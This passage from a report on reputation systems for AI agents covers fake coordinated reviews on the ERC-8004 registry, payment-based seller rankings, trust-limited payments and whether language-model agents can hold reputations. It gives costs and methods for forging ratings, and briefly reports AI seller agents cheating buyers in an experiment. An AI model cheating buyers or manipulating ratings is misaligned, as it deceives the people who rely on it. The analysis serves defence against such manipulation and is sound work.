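A shared funder does not prove that reviewers are working together, because a cryptocurrency exchange may send money to many unrelated customers from one account, and a company may fund accounts for its users. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding that came from programs on the blockchain. When they explain their method, they call the flagged groups candidate campaigns, but in the abstract they state that the flagged reviewers show coordinated Sybil behaviour. If their method caught every false reviewer but also flagged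 30% of honest ones, false reviewers would make up 62% of reviewers on Ethereum, 42% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base.

Some flagged reviewers may have been real customers. On Base, 669 ratings included a code that matched a real payment, and the published totals imply that at least 612 of these ratings came from flagged reviewers. But the codes do not show that the reviewers paid the agents they rated. Nearly all the payments went through one shared holding account, and some operators may have been paying their own agents.

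Other evidence makes it unlikely that most ratings on Base came from customers. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of payment that agents normally use, and 41% of the rated agents had not provided a link to a description of themselves.

Some flagged ratings lowered agents' scores. The large group on BNB Smart Chain gave exactly 70 in 73% of its ratings. When an agent on that chain also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically raised its score by about nine points. The group might have been running an automated testing service rather than promoting its own agents. Even so, a buyer should not treat thousands of ratings from one operator as independent opinions.

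Manipulation is also very cheap. The median fee for posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. With scores limited to 100, an agent with n ratings averaging m needs n(90−m)/10 perfect ratings, rounded up, to reach an average of 90. The median agent needed only one, while an electrician with 20 ratings averaging 85 would need ten. Unlike ordinary review sites, the registry sets almost no limit on scores, so a single rating of about −155,000 could bring an average of 99.9 across 1,552 ratings down to zero.

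### Ratings built from payments

An agent might learn more from whom people pay than from ratings that anyone can leave for free. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes using payments to rate sellers, starting from the sellers a buyer has already used. The paper draws on 66.1 million payments made over 157 days on 16 blockchains through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web service when requesting it. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar that most of these payments use.

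To rate electricians for a household, the method would start with the tradespeople the household had paid, such as a plumber, then find the plumber's other customers and the electricians they had paid. An electrician's rating is the maximum flow from the household to him through these payments, as in Karlan and colleagues' model of referral, but with money spent instead of the value of friendships.

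Suppose the household has paid the plumber 4. Another of his customers has paid him and the electrician 8 each, and a third has paid them 1 each. The maximum flow is 4, because the flow out of the household can't exceed what it has spent. This limit makes many sellers tie, so Ramji and colleagues also tried two looser versions. One calculates the flow through each customer separately and adds the results, giving 4 + 1 = 5. The other multiplies the household's 4 by the number of customers the plumber and electrician share, giving 8. This last version best predicted which new seller a buyer would choose.

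A forger can invent customers and have them pay him any amount, because he gets the money back. But to affect the household's ratings, they must also pay sellers the household already uses, such as its plumber, who keep the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the forger's rating cannot exceed what his false customers have paid those sellers, however many customers he invents.

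The researchers tested the method on 813 buyers who later paid a new seller, and calculated what it would cost a forger to reach the top of all their lists.

| Ranking by | Buyers whose next new seller ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Customers shared with the buyer's known sellers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
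| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts about as well as counting shared customers but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending. A place in the top five would cost a forger only 4% of that spending, which matters because a household that asks for several quotes may contact sellers further down the list. A forger could also target one large buyer. Reaching first place for the largest, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

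This protection reduces coverage, because the method can rank only sellers connected to the buyer through earlier payments. The list included the buyer's actual next choice 91% of the time with 90 days of records and 71% of the time with 15 days. These figures come from an unusually favourable group. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the records could be tested, because the others did not pay an established seller that was new to them within 30 days. A buyer with no past payments gets no ranking. A new seller cannot appear until a connected customer has paid him, so he still starts at a disadvantage.

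The proof also assumes that the forger does not own any of the sellers a buyer already uses. A dishonest electrician could offer cheap, honest gutter cleaning to the whole street and then have his fake customers pay that business too. A payment also does not show that the work was necessary. When the method gives more weight to larger payments, an electrician who sells unnecessary fuse boards may rank above one who replaces a breaker.

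*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to limit payments instead of ranking sellers. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to each other, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the work, and a bad report uses it up permanently. Honest buyers can lose no more to a group of false identities than the trust that honest participants have extended to the group. In tests, adding up to 10,000 false identities did not raise this limit. Such a system might stop a kitchen fitter from collecting deposits from thirty households at once. It would do less to prevent unnecessary repairs, because a satisfied customer's report frees the trust for the fitter to use again.

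### Whether an agent can have a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that even a genuine good record tells buyers nothing about the seller's next job if the seller is an agent built on a language model. This report has so far assumed otherwise. They list eight conditions that reputation depends on. A seller must keep one identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, and find a new identity costly. Others must be able to observe its behaviour, both sides must remember it, punishment must hurt the seller, and others must learn from seeing that punishment.

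People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body and cannot easily abandon their record. An agent's operator can replace its model, instructions or memory while keeping its name and ratings. The operator can also delete an agent with a bad record and start again, or copy a trusted one and change how the copy behaves. Hu and colleagues conclude that high ratings can then do harm, because buyers trust an agent that may have little in common with the one that earned the ratings.

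One objection is that companies have useful reputations even though they also replace their staff. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people who can lose money or jobs. They accept that an agent's operator can play this role today, but they expect operators to become harder to find as agents hire other agents, and they expect some agents to have no operator. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often buyers will be able to hold a person responsible.

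The deposit experiment is also some evidence against their view that punishment cannot work on agents. Lei's sellers could not suffer, but they cheated less when cheating could cost them money. An agent that aims to make a profit may respond to a fine even if it has no feelings about its reputation, but only while it keeps that aim and has something to lose.

Hu and colleagues would prefer to monitor agents as they work and stop them when they break rules. They also suggest tying an agent's identity to its exact software, so that any change resets its reputation. That would prevent an operator from secretly replacing a trusted agent. But an honest operator would face a newcomer's disadvantages again after every update, and might put off updates that fix security problems.

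The critique applies less to an electrician who does the wiring himself, because the same person comes whichever agent answers his phone. It applies more to brokers. Premium Home Service allegedly looked for a contractor only after the customer had booked, so customers could have learned little about who would come next from even genuine ratings of one of its invented firms. An agent choosing for a household should therefore ask who will do the work and look for that person's record.

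### Sending an agent to choose an electrician

The results about buyers are the most likely to apply to local services, since a household's agent might run on much the same models as the simulated buyers. Without specific instructions, it may choose the cheapest electrician and give too little weight to his ratings. Karten's experiment suggests that telling the agent what to check would help and take little effort. The agent could also do checks that most people skip, such as looking up the other 28 electrical firms that "Lance Smith" had praised, or finding out whether a licence under a slightly different name belongs to the same electrician.

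The ERC-8004 registry shows what can happen where ratings need no purchase and accounts cost almost nothing. Some sites that review tradespeople come close to this, and an agent that simply averages the ratings on such a site is easy to manipulate. The ERC-8004 figures are not an estimate of how many local reviews are fake, because the registry was new and much of what people rated on it hardly existed.

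Payment records might work better in a town than among software agents, because people in the same town use many of the same tradespeople. A household that has paid three tradespeople in the past few years, each with 150 other customers, is connected to as many as 450 people. If one in five of them has hired an electrician, the household's agent has up to 90 payments to learn from. But banks and platforms keep these records private, and publishing them would reveal who employs a carer or whose house is empty during building work. A platform that handles payments for local jobs could calculate the ratings from its records without publishing the records themselves.

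The household could also tell its agent which neighbours it trusts, and the agent could ask them whom they have hired. This would give the agent some of the knowledge that the simulated buyers lacked, if it contacted the neighbours on numbers the household already had. A household new to the town knows no neighbours and has no record of past payments there, so its agent would have to rely on public ratings or ask the electrician to come and see the fault.
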